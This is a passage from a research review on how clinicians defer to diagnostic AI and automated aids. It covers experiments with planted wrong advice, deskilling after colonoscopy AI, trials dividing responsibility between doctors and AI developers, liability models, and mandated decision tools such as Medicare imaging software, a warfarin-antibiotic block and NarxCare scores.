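An earlier and larger experiment was less encouraging. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes how Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians in 13 American states to find the cause of patients' breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, 75.9% with a standard AI model and 77.4% when the model also gave explanations. With a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds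 of the participants had not known that an AI could be biased in this way, so they may not have recognised the warning signs in its explanations.

Written explanations can make wrong advice more convincing, at least to people without medical training. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an August 2026 study in Nature Medicine in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. Explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. If those figures are percentage points, the explanations would improve laypeople's overall accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time.

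The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while other people treat it as more evidence for the answer.

However, the doctors were more likely to defer when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion, particularly if it came with an explanation. This is stronger support than the mammogram results for having doctors form their own opinion first. The two studies used different tasks and types of explanation, so it is not clear which difference matters.

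In the opinion article *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane writes that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises radiologists to treat a heatmap as a reason to look again.

Another possible remedy, teaching doctors about AI, doesn't seem to be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course made doctors less vulnerable.

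### Skill when the tool is switched off

A clinician who relies on a tool might also become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. The researchers measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at procedures done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it.

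Before AI was introduced, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unassisted procedures (22.4%). The fall was unlikely to be due to chance. The doctors may have come to rely on the software to point out adenomas.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or compare them with doctors who never used it. The patients might have differed in the second period, or detection might have fallen for seasonal or other reasons. The study covered one country and was too short to show whether any loss of skill would last. The study does not establish that AI caused the decline, but it is a reason to test clinicians' unaided performance regularly.

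Even if AI caused the six-point fall in Poland, the doctors there might still find more adenomas overall while the software is running. In two randomised trials that the review cites, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Those gains are larger than the fall, though they come from different doctors and patients. The loss would matter most when the software failed or a doctor moved to a hospital without it.

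The first Penda study points in the other direction. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues think the alerts taught clinicians to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians might also have learned to write notes that did not trigger alerts, and the study did not test them without the tool. A tool that comments on a clinician's own plan may preserve skill better than one that finds the problem for her, but no study described here has compared the two.

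### Why planted errors exaggerate the harm to patients

How often deference harms patients depends on how often the tool is wrong when the clinician would have been right, and on how often the clinician then follows it. Experiments can help estimate the second rate, but their designers choose the first. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in at least 30% of cases in the study by Pesapane's team, and in 28 of 60 cases in Taib's study.

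In Taib's study, sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on 14 missed cancers, or about 4.5 extra misses per reader. That is equivalent to 750 extra misses per 10,000 mammograms, but cancer is far rarer in real screening. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the older version of a commercial tool gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%.

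Suppose radiologists working alone would find 60 cancers among 10,000 women, and a tool fails to mark six of them. If using the tool reduces the radiologists' detection of those six by 32 percentage points, they will miss about two more cancers. This estimate is rough because a cancer without the highest score may still have a mark on it. Two in 10,000 is far below 750, and in MASAI, AI-supported screening found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women. But in a programme that screened a million women, two in 10,000 would be 200 more missed cancers.

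Researchers calculate the other figure, the share of wrong suggestions that clinicians follow, only from cases where the tool was wrong, so planting more errors does not in itself inflate it. The figure might even be too low, because people catch fewer of a tool's errors when it is usually right. Cancer is also much rarer in practice than in these tests. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people more often miss what they are looking for when it is rare.

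However, no patient depended on the answers in these experiments, and participants might have checked more carefully if they had been responsible for the outcome. The rates also vary with the task and how plausible the wrong advice is, so a hospital cannot assume that a figure such as 36% applies to its own staff.

Hospitals can measure how often their own tool is wrong. In an editorial on Taib's study, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its patients. She warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice when a software update has made it worse.

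## Do accuracy gains survive when the clinician is less accountable?

Accuracy gains may shrink when clinicians are less accountable, but few studies have tested this directly. In one randomised trial, doctors who read that they shared responsibility equally with an AI's developers diagnosed about 50% of cases correctly, compared with about 60% for doctors who read that they were fully responsible. Doctors who saw reminders of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI did best, at 72%. In economic models, a doctor who faces few of the consequences of a mistake may stop checking a tool, but liability can also distort her choices. In interviews, doctors said they still felt wholly responsible, so new rules may not quickly change how they work.

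### Telling doctors who is responsible

Liu and Wu ran the trial online between December 2025 and January 2026 (*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, 2026). They randomly assigned 105 licensed hospital physicians to four groups, then excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group. Most were under 41, and about four in five had used AI tools for at least six months.

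Each doctor worked through ten written cases from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, they gave their own diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasoning. They went on to the next case if the two diagnoses matched; otherwise, they could either keep their own diagnosis or change it.

The groups differed only in what the researchers told them about responsibility.

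| Group | How the researchers divided responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No stated division | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | The doctor alone is responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | The doctor and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | Reminders of responsibility appear when the doctor and the AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.040 |

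The dynamic group's diagnostic accuracy was about 12.5 percentage points higher than the control group's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 4 to 21 percentage points.

The comparison between full and equal responsibility is the most relevant to this section's question. Doctors who shared responsibility equally scored 10 points lower than those with full responsibility, a difference that was barely statistically significant (*P* = .047). It would no longer be significant after a standard correction for Liu and Wu's six accuracy comparisons, whereas the dynamic group's advantage would remain significant. The equal group also scored 9.6 points below the control group, but chance could explain that gap.

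The last column measures confidence calibration, the difference between doctors' confidence and their accuracy, so a lower number is better. The researchers converted confidence ratings from a seven-point scale to a scale from 0 to 1 before comparing them with accuracy. They seem to have compared averages, because a case-by-case score of 0.040 would mean that doctors were almost certain whenever they were right and had almost no confidence whenever they were wrong.

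If the equal group's gap was mostly overconfidence, its average confidence was close to 0.88, or more than 6 out of 7, although only half of its diagnoses were correct. That would be dangerous in a clinic, because a doctor who feels sure has little reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

### The same willingness to change, with opposite results

The four groups were about equally accurate until they saw the AI's advice. Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups then agreed with the AI more often than the others did, and changed their diagnoses more often. These two groups did not differ significantly on either measure, but their final accuracy was 22 points apart.

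The number of changes therefore cannot explain the results. The dynamic group must have been better at choosing which advice to accept, or the equal group worse. The outcomes did not include the number of changes from a right answer to a wrong one, so it is unclear how much each of these contributed.

Liu and Wu suggest that doctors who shared responsibility may have left some of the thinking to the AI, because people often do less when they share a task. They did not measure how responsible the doctors felt, so this is a guess. Doctors in both the equal and dynamic groups reported less mental effort and took less of the credit for the diagnoses. The dynamic group was accurate even though it took less credit.

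The reminders may have worked simply because a message that appears at the moment of disagreement makes a doctor stop and think, whatever it says about responsibility. To separate the two effects, researchers would need another group that saw a neutral message, such as "please look at the case again", at the same moment. The benefit might also fade in practice if doctors grew used to the reminders, as they do to other alerts.

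The trial changed a statement on a screen but did not change anyone's legal liability. The patients were invented, so a wrong answer could not lead to a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing. Because every group had AI advice, the trial cannot show how much accuracy the AI added or whether shared responsibility cancelled that gain.

A replication would also be useful because the groups were small and the doctors knew what they had been told about responsibility. The researchers filed their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. They describe simple randomisation, but the 96 doctors were split into four groups of exactly 24, which that method would produce only about once in 900 attempts. The platform may have filled quotas instead, which would be harmless if assignment was still random.

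### What pilots and students did

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before doctors had chatbots. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that flagged events needing attention and gave instructions for handling them. The aid did not flag six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

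| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students gained about 11 correct responses by using the aid and lost about six (calculated from the other totals), for a net gain of five. The researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate. The students even underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was 94%, but this general doubt did not stop them from following it in particular cases.

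This experiment did not vary accountability, but if accountability prevented half of the six extra mistakes, the net gain would rise from five correct responses to about eight.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in the flight-simulation experiment mentioned earlier and found that accountability reduced automation bias. Wilkins (2019), in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance. In an earlier paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported a similar pattern among people who felt accountable.

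The results were less encouraging for professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked airline pilots to fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

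The pilots and the Chinese doctors may have reacted alike because both already assumed that they would be held responsible for mistakes. Telling the doctors that they were fully responsible would then have given them no new information, and it raised their accuracy by only 0.4 points over the control group. Reducing their responsibility could still matter, because that would be news to them. The lower score in the equal group fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence.

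### Answering for the result or for the method

A clinician can be held accountable for the outcome of a decision or for how she made it. Suppose a GP sends a man with a swollen calf home without a scan. Under outcome accountability, her employer asks whether he turned out to have a clot, while under process accountability it asks whether she examined the leg, considered the risk score and had a good reason for her choice.

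Outcomes are a poor guide to whether a clinician is checking a tool. If the tool is right for 95 patients in 100, a GP who copies every answer will get a good result for those 95. Her manager could review dozens of cases without noticing that she has stopped examining patients' legs. A review of her process could reveal this after any consultation, for example by showing that she didn't record her own view before opening the score.

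However, a process is easy to fake. A busy GP can type "leg examined, torn muscle considered" in a few seconds, and a manager who counts completed boxes will accept it. A reviewer would also sometimes need to ask why a clinician followed the tool, not only why she overrode it.

Negligence law combines accountability for process with accountability for outcome. A court asks how the doctor reached her decision, but usually only after a patient has been harmed. She therefore isn't questioned about the many times she followed the tool without thinking and it happened to be right.

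In their simulations, Skitka's team held people accountable mainly for results. The reminders in the Chinese trial were closer to process accountability, because they appeared while the doctor was still deciding. No experiment described here has directly compared the two kinds of accountability among clinicians, so it is too early to say that process accountability works better with medical AI.

### When a check is worth the effort

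Economists explain the problem through incentives. An independent check takes time and effort, and its benefit to the doctor depends on how much of the cost of a mistake she would bear. Checking pays her when

liability share × loss × reduction in the probability of error > cost of effort.

Suppose a serious mistake causes a loss of $200,000, and a check that takes $50 worth of the doctor's time and effort reduces the probability of that mistake by 0.001. The check prevents an average loss of $200. If the doctor bears the whole loss, she gains that $200 and will check. She will not check if she bears only 20% of the loss, because she then gains $40, and her share must exceed 25% for the gain to be more than $50.

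A clinician who bears 20% of the losses from an error skips a check that is worth four times its cost. Together, her patients, the hospital and the software maker lose more than she saves. If a single check protected them all, they would be better off paying her to do it.

As a tool improves, a check finds fewer mistakes, and the doctor needs a larger share of the loss to make checking worthwhile.

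| Mistakes a check prevents | Average loss avoided | Share at which checking breaks even for her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 | 25% |
| 1 in 2,000 | $100 | 50% |
| 1 in 4,000 | $50 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 | None, because the check costs more than it saves |

In the second row, a doctor with a 40% share of the loss would stop checking even though a check still prevents twice as much loss as it costs. In the last row, she would be right to stop. A fall in checking does not always leave patients worse off, because an accurate tool can justify less checking.

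The dividing line also depends on the cost of a check. If the software showed the relevant scan beside its answer and cut that cost from $50 to $20, a doctor in the first row would check at any share above 10%. A hospital that makes checking quicker may achieve as much as one that makes doctors bear more of the blame. A crowded clinic has the opposite effect because it raises the cost of every check.

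The doctor's true share is hard to calculate. Insurance reduces the damages she pays herself, and if real jurors are as lenient as mock jurors towards doctors who follow a tool, her risk falls further. But guilt, a damaged reputation or the loss of her licence could harm her much more than the legal damages.

### A platform that prefers quick confirmation

In *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, Xiao (2026) builds a model of this kind for a company that offers online consultations. The company decides how many doctors to employ and what share of the loss they bear when a diagnosis is wrong. Each doctor then chooses whether to quickly confirm the AI's answer or make a diagnosis without it.

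Suppose a doctor can confirm the tool's diagnosis in five minutes and be right 90% of the time, or diagnose independently in ten minutes and be right 95% of the time. She values avoiding the extra effort at $60. If each mistake causes a $2,000 loss, independent diagnosis saves an average of $100 per patient (0.05 × $2,000). She therefore chooses it only if she bears more than 60% of the loss.

The company prefers to give the doctor a 40% share. Raising her share moves some losses from the company to her, but it brings legal and administrative costs and makes doctors harder to keep. At 40%, the doctors confirm the AI's answers, and the company needs only five of them to handle 50 patients an hour, compared with nine if they diagnosed independently.

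Xiao estimates that the company's costs under this policy are about $10,100 an hour, compared with $8,500 for the arrangement that is best for society. That arrangement must use independent diagnosis, because mistakes under quick confirmation alone cost $10,000 an hour (50 patients × 10% × $2,000). The real gap is larger than the difference of about $1,600 between these totals, because the company's figure leaves out the $4,000 an hour that its doctors bear.

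These numbers are illustrative, chosen to make the model work rather than measured at a real company. The conclusion also depends on doctors being more accurate without the AI. If the AI's answers were right 97% of the time and independent diagnoses 95%, pushing doctors towards independence would increase mistakes. The model has no middle option, such as confirming most answers quickly and checking only the doubtful ones.

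### When liability distorts the choice

More liability does not always make doctors more careful in useful ways. Dai and Singh, in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, model a doctor who must choose between a standard treatment and a nonstandard one, such as a higher dose of a cancer drug. She can first ask an AI which treatment suits the patient. Under a liability rule based on current practice, she risks being held liable if she gives the nonstandard treatment and the patient is harmed. That risk is greater if the AI advised against the treatment and smaller if the AI recommended it.

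When a clinician asks the AI, she creates evidence that may help or hurt her later. If she is almost sure which treatment is right, the AI adds little and is unlikely to contradict her. She may still use it because an insurer pays her to, then ignore the answer. When she is less sure, the AI could help, but it is also more likely to contradict her, so she may avoid asking.

A more accurate AI can make this worse for some patients. Its advice carries more weight as evidence, so ignoring it becomes riskier. A doctor who expects to ignore the advice therefore has more reason not to consult the AI. If an insurer paid for the AI only when the doctor followed its advice, she would have less reason to use it needlessly.

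Dai and Singh also consider a proposed rule that would make the AI's recommendation the standard of care. A doctor would be protected from liability for harm to a patient only if she had followed the recommendation. This would reduce some kinds of misuse but increase others, and neither the proposed rule nor the current one is better for every patient. The proposed rule would also remove the legal reward for catching the AI's mistakes. In the sum above, the doctor's liability share would be zero whenever she followed the AI, so an independent check would never be worth her effort.

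In *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI*, Mao, Huang and Shen (2026) ask how much liability a government should impose on doctors who depart from standard care. In their model, the government cannot tell which doctors are skilled, and each doctor chooses whether to follow standard care, her own judgement or the AI's recommendation. Setting the same level of liability for all doctors often achieves as good a result as the government could if it knew each doctor's skill, particularly when standard care is reliable or the AI is very accurate.

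As AI improves, the best level of liability may fall steadily or rise first and then fall, depending on how uncertain the standard treatment is. A government that relaxed liability as soon as AI became more accurate could therefore do so too early.

| Model | What the doctor chooses | Effect of liability | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple check | Whether to check the tool's answer | A larger share makes checking more likely | Checking reduces mistakes |
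| Xiao | Quick confirmation or independent diagnosis | A share above the threshold makes her diagnose alone | Doctors are more accurate alone |
| Dai and Singh | Whether to ask the AI, and whether to follow it | She may avoid the AI in uncertain cases | The AI's advice can count for or against her |
| Mao and colleagues | Standard treatment, her own judgement or the AI's advice | It discourages departures from standard care, and the best level may rise before it falls | The government cannot see her skill |

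The models predict different effects of liability partly because they give the doctor different choices. More liability for mistakes encourages her to check the AI's answer if she has already seen it, but may encourage her to avoid seeing it if she can. These models show which details of a liability rule researchers should test, but they are not evidence of how doctors behave.

### Doctors who still feel wholly responsible

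The simple incentive model predicts less checking only if doctors notice that their share of accountability has fallen. *It's still 100% on me* describes interviews with 19 American physicians about an imagined tool that recommends drugs and doses. They did not feel that AI had reduced their share. One said that they would be the one "killing a patient" if the tool missed something important. Another said, "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's."

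*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) reports on ten physicians who appear to be among the same 19, so the two studies are not independent evidence. The paper also cites research showing that doctors misjudge their legal risk and that policy changes do little to alter their perception of it. A law that moved liability to software makers might therefore have little immediate effect on how carefully doctors work. The effect could grow as doctors trained under the new law replaced those who remembered the old one.

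Although the doctors felt responsible, all ten worried that physicians would rely too much on the AI. One described how tempting it is, on a busy day, "to just like, not have to think about things anymore". This fits the incentive model, in which a doctor may skip a check because she has less time to spare, even if her share of the blame is unchanged.

Their sense of responsibility could also lead them to ignore good advice from the tool. Most of the ten said they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. A doctor who always did this would avoid the tool's mistakes but gain nothing from its corrections. Psychiatrists in an earlier study worried instead about having to defend a decision to depart from the AI, so doctors evidently disagree about which choice is legally safer.

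Fear of blame can also lead to defensive medicine. In a 2010 survey cited by Mansi and Riedl, 78% of American physicians strongly agreed that relying on clinical judgement instead of diagnostic tests was becoming riskier. That survey concerned malpractice in general, not AI. Several of the interviewed doctors planned to protect themselves by consulting a specialist and recording the conversation. One would do so before prescribing a drug even when confident in the decision. A second opinion may catch a mistake, but seeking one for every prescription could use up the time the tool was meant to save.

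The doctor mentioned earlier who might hide the tool from patients feared it would suggest that "I'm no better than the computer I sit in front of". Other doctors were reluctant to use its feedback buttons. American doctors already have to click through certain drug warnings, which creates a record that they accepted responsibility. The reluctant doctors feared that ticking a box to report an AI error could count against them in the same way.

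One physician asked whether noticing a mistake would create a duty to warn colleagues, and would have emailed the medical director instead of using the tool's own reporting feature. Developers and hospitals need reports of mistakes to find out where a tool fails. If clinicians are afraid to send them, the next doctor may receive the same wrong advice.

The interviews were about an imaginary tool, and the doctors may behave differently with a real one. The doctors were also from the United States, where fear of lawsuits is common. Still, the interviews help explain why full responsibility had no added effect in the Chinese trial, if the doctors there also assumed from the start that they would be blamed.

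### When the gain lasts, shrinks or reverses

A clinician who always follows the tool becomes more accurate only if the tool is more accurate than she was alone, as the earlier example of 1,000 patients showed.

An accuracy gain is therefore most likely to last if the tool is and remains clearly better than the clinician, because clinicians can then become somewhat less careful without cancelling the benefit. It should also last if they keep checking for reasons other than liability, such as professional pride, quick access to the evidence, or a colleague who asks how they reached their decisions. Results from the dynamic group in the Chinese trial suggest that well-timed reminders could help, but only a trial with real patients can show whether they keep working after the first few weeks.

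Moving all the blame for errors to the software maker can shrink the accuracy gain, because clinicians who could have caught many of the tool's mistakes may no longer have a reason to look for them. Leaving all the blame with clinicians can also shrink the gain, because they may feel so exposed that they ignore good advice or avoid the tool in difficult cases.

The accuracy gain would become a loss only if the tool were less accurate than the clinician and she followed it anyway. This could happen when a hospital buys a tool suited to a different group of patients, or when an update makes a good tool worse. A clinician who expects to answer for how she used the tool has a reason to notice the problem. She also needs to be able to report it without fearing that the report will be used as evidence against her.

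## Should diagnostic tools be compulsory, and what happened where they were?

There is a reasonable case for requiring clinicians to consult a tool that has already improved decisions in similar clinics, but a much weaker one for requiring them to follow it. The United States passed a law requiring doctors to consult software before ordering scans, but abandoned the requirement before enforcing it. A computer block on prescribing two drugs that are dangerous together came close to forcing doctors to follow the software. It changed prescribing sharply but delayed treatment for four patients. Deaths from sepsis fell in New York after the state made hospitals adopt treatment protocols, though that rule did not require software. None of these mandates made doctors accept a diagnosis from an AI system, and researchers almost never asked patients what they thought of the mandates.

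### The American law on scans

In 2014 the US Congress passed a law to reduce needless scans among patients of Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. According to the *Appropriate Use Criteria Program* web page of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, anyone who ordered a CT, MRI, PET or nuclear medicine scan for a Medicare patient would have to consult approved software first or have a member of staff do it. The software would report whether the order fitted the guidelines or whether no guideline applied.

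The law required doctors to consult the tool, but they could still order the scan. Doctors whose orders were far out of line with the guidelines would eventually have needed permission in advance.

Medicare planned to enforce the rule through payment. The practice or hospital that performed the scan had to show on its claim that the ordering doctor had consulted the software. A radiology practice could therefore have lost money because a doctor elsewhere had not consulted it.

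Reporting was voluntary from July 2018, and a testing period without penalties began in January 2020. CMS extended the testing period during the pandemic, then paused the whole programme and withdrew its regulations from January 2024. According to a summary by the American College of Radiology (ACR), CMS said it had "exhausted all reasonable options" for making the programme work as the law required. The difficulty was checking claims as they came in. CMS never penalised anyone under the rule, so after ten years of preparation there is no evidence of what effect the full mandate would have had.

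Many doctors were glad when the Medicare requirement ended. Fornell, a trade editor, had already noted in *New Medicare Legislation Mandates Clinical Decision Support* (2014) that many physicians thought such software called their professional judgement into question. In Cardiovascular Business, the president of a society of heart-imaging specialists called the requirement an "unneeded burden".

Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill in July 2026 that would revive the duty to consult guidelines, according to AuntMinnie's *Societies applaud introduction of Patients First Act*. Doctors would keep their clinical judgement and only have to document that they had consulted the guidelines. AHRA's *Will Congress Revive Appropriate Use Criteria This Year* explains that Medicare would collect data on doctors' compliance from the software instead of from every claim. That would solve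 the problem with claims, but doctors might feel pressure to follow the software if they knew it was sending Medicare a record of each order.

### What a trial run had already found

Medicare had tried the idea on a smaller scale before the law passed. In a two-year demonstration that began in October 2011, 3,916 doctors in five groups of practices had to consult software whenever they ordered one of 12 common types of scan. Joining was voluntary, and nobody lost payment for failing to consult. For the first six months, the software rated the orders without showing doctors the ratings. After that, doctors saw each rating and could keep, change or cancel the order.

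Timbie, Hussey and colleagues (2014), in *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Final Evaluation*, reported that the software could not rate 65% of the 139,757 orders. Sometimes no guideline existed for the patient's problem, and sometimes the doctor had not entered the details needed to match one. The share of rated orders judged appropriate rose in four of the five groups, but the share of unrated orders also changed, so the rise was not clear evidence of better decisions. Only two groups ordered significantly fewer scans than comparable doctors outside the demonstration, and the difference was one or two scans per 100 patients.

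Doctors in focus groups estimated that ordering a scan took 3.9 minutes before the demonstration and 7.2 minutes during it, which adds up to 55 extra hours per 1,000 orders. Suppose the software could rate 350 of those orders and rated 35 of them inappropriate. In most of the groups, doctors changed or cancelled between 2% and 10% of such orders, which would be about one to four of the 35. That is a lot of clinical time for so few changed decisions, although the time estimates came from 58 people's memories, and some doctors may have thought harder before placing an order at all.

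Doctors also found ways around the software. One said that "people learned what box could be checked to get the test". Others confirmed every order automatically to save time. Some sent patients to a specialist who would probably order the scan anyway, so that the order would count against the specialist's record.

At least one heart specialist, required only to consult the software, felt forced to follow it. The specialist described running "into a wall" when the software rated a heart scan inappropriate, and ordering a treadmill test that seemed less suitable. Yet the demonstration required every system to let doctors confirm any order they believed was right. Either this system didn't work as intended or the specialist didn't know how to override the rating.

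Timbie and colleagues also held two focus groups, with 13 patients in total. None knew that software had rated their scans, and more than 80% of the doctors surveyed thought their own patients didn't know either. The demonstration therefore couldn't show how patients react to a mandate they know about. Timbie and colleagues thought patients might resist if they felt a computer program was refusing scans they believed they needed.

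Two randomised trials of similar software also found little change. In *Clinical Decision Support for Radiology Imaging*, researchers gave the software to half the providers at Aurora, an American health system, for a year from December 2016. Those providers ordered fewer of the scans the software targeted, but the total number of expensive scans did not change. Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support fails to reduce inappropriate imaging requests* describes a trial in 26 departments of three German university hospitals. The trial found no notable difference in scan requests, radiation or costs. Few doctors changed an order the software had rated inappropriate, and a few switched to a less appropriate test.

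The timing of the advice may be part of the problem. Doctors in the Medicare demonstration said they would have liked help while deciding which scan to order, but the software assessed the order after they had chosen, when changing it meant extra work. Making the software compulsory would not have fixed it, though a different tool might do better.

### Alert fatigue

Each compulsory check competes with the others for the clinician's attention. Suppose a doctor sees 20 alerts a day, four of which matter, and she acts on three of those four. Her hospital then adds 40 compulsory alerts a day, two of which matter. If the extra volume means she acts on only 40% of the important alerts, she will act on an average of 2.4 out of six a day, which is fewer than before.

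*Alert fatigue as a consequence of external accountability approaches to patient safety*, a doctoral thesis (Hussain, 2021), draws on interviews with hospital staff and a study of documents to explain why alerts multiply. Hospitals have to satisfy a growing number of outside bodies, including accreditors, insurers, government incentive programmes and patient groups. Alerts are one way to show that they are complying, and the outside bodies that ask for more alerts don't have to read the existing ones.

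Better design can help. Hussain also ran a randomised simulation in which trainee doctors prescribed opioids with either conventional pop-up warnings or the same kind of advice built into the ordering process, without interruptions. Two senior doctors independently rated the second group's prescriptions as more appropriate. A review in the same thesis found that clinicians' acceptance of alerts could depend on the design and on whether the alert suited their role.

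These results matter for mandates because a hospital can comply with most rules by adding a pop-up. Rule-makers should consider how the advice appears, and perhaps should have to remove an old alert before adding a new one.

### A block on two drugs

A hospital can overcome alert fatigue by making an alert impossible to ignore. Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a trial from August 2006 to February 2007, published in 2010. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

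Clinicians were under a strong mandate to follow the alert, which blocked the order unless they certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop". The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the block or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

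Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 blocks (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 alerts in the control group (13.5%). But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. None came to harm.

At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders anyway. The block prevented about 85 more, with one known delay for about every 21 orders prevented. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many serious bleeds the block prevented, which these figures do not include. The study counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient needed the drug and went without it.

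The ethics board at first refused to approve the trial because the block seemed so obviously better than the usual system that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical. Strom concluded that hospitals should test such systems the way they test treatments, because the systems can also have side effects.

A milder form of compulsion achieved less. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert about warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers that clinicians had to answer before they could continue. It worked no better than a standard alert that they could ignore. Requiring a response is easy to introduce and enforce, but it doesn't make anyone think about the answer.

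### Prescription databases and risk scores

Most American states require doctors to check a database of a patient's past prescriptions before they prescribe opioids or certain other controlled drugs. In California, the licensing board can discipline a doctor who doesn't check it.

Hussain reproduces the alert that one Californian health system used to remind its doctors of this duty. Even in an outpatient pain clinic, the alert listed exemptions for emergency departments, surgery and hospices, so doctors had to work out which parts applied to them. Some doctors found it useful because it helped them comply with the law. The alert also had buttons for recording that the patient was exempt or that the database was unavailable, which a hurried doctor could misuse.

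Making a tool compulsory seems to matter. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) found that signs of misuse, such as patients getting opioids from many doctors, fell in states that required doctors to check the state's prescription database. It found no effect in states that had a database but did not require doctors to use it.

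Fewer opioid prescriptions do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. The economist Bokyung Kim (2021) found in *Must-access prescription drug monitoring programs and the opioid overdose epidemic* that heroin deaths rose after states introduced the requirement, probably because some people who could no longer get prescribed opioids turned to illegal ones.

In many states, the database also shows a risk score from NarxCare, a commercial product that converts a patient's prescription history into numbers from 000 to 999, with higher numbers for greater risk. The law requires doctors to check the record but does not require them to follow the score, and the company says that doctors should not rely on the score alone. But a doctor who prescribes to someone with a high score may worry about having to defend that decision to her licensing board.

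Some patients say that doctors refused to treat them because of a score. *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (Szalavitz, 2021) describes a woman in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful condition of the womb lining. A hospital discharged her while she was still in severe pain, and her gynaecologist's practice then stopped treating her, citing a NarxCare report. She eventually learned that her score was probably high because the database listed her dogs' prescriptions under her name.

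This case shows how a mandate to consult a tool can harm a patient even when the doctor only has to look at the score, though one case can't show how often this happens. The patient may never see the score and so can't point out the mistake. In the imagined consultations used in earlier experiments, the worst a patient could suffer was doubt about the doctor. Here the tool classed the patient as a risk, and she lost her doctors' trust.

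### Sepsis in New York

In 2013, after 12-year-old Rory Staunton died of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, New York State ordered its hospitals to adopt protocols for recognising and treating the condition quickly. Hospitals also had to report to the state how they treated sepsis patients and what happened to them. The hospitals were responsible for getting their doctors to carry out steps such as taking blood cultures and giving antibiotics within three hours.

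*Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults With Sepsis* (Kahn, Davis and colleagues, 2019) used records of about a million hospital admissions to compare New York, which required hospitals to follow sepsis protocols, with four states that had no such rule. The share of patients who died fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals and for earlier trends, mortality in New York was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected (confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4) by the tenth quarter after the rule began.

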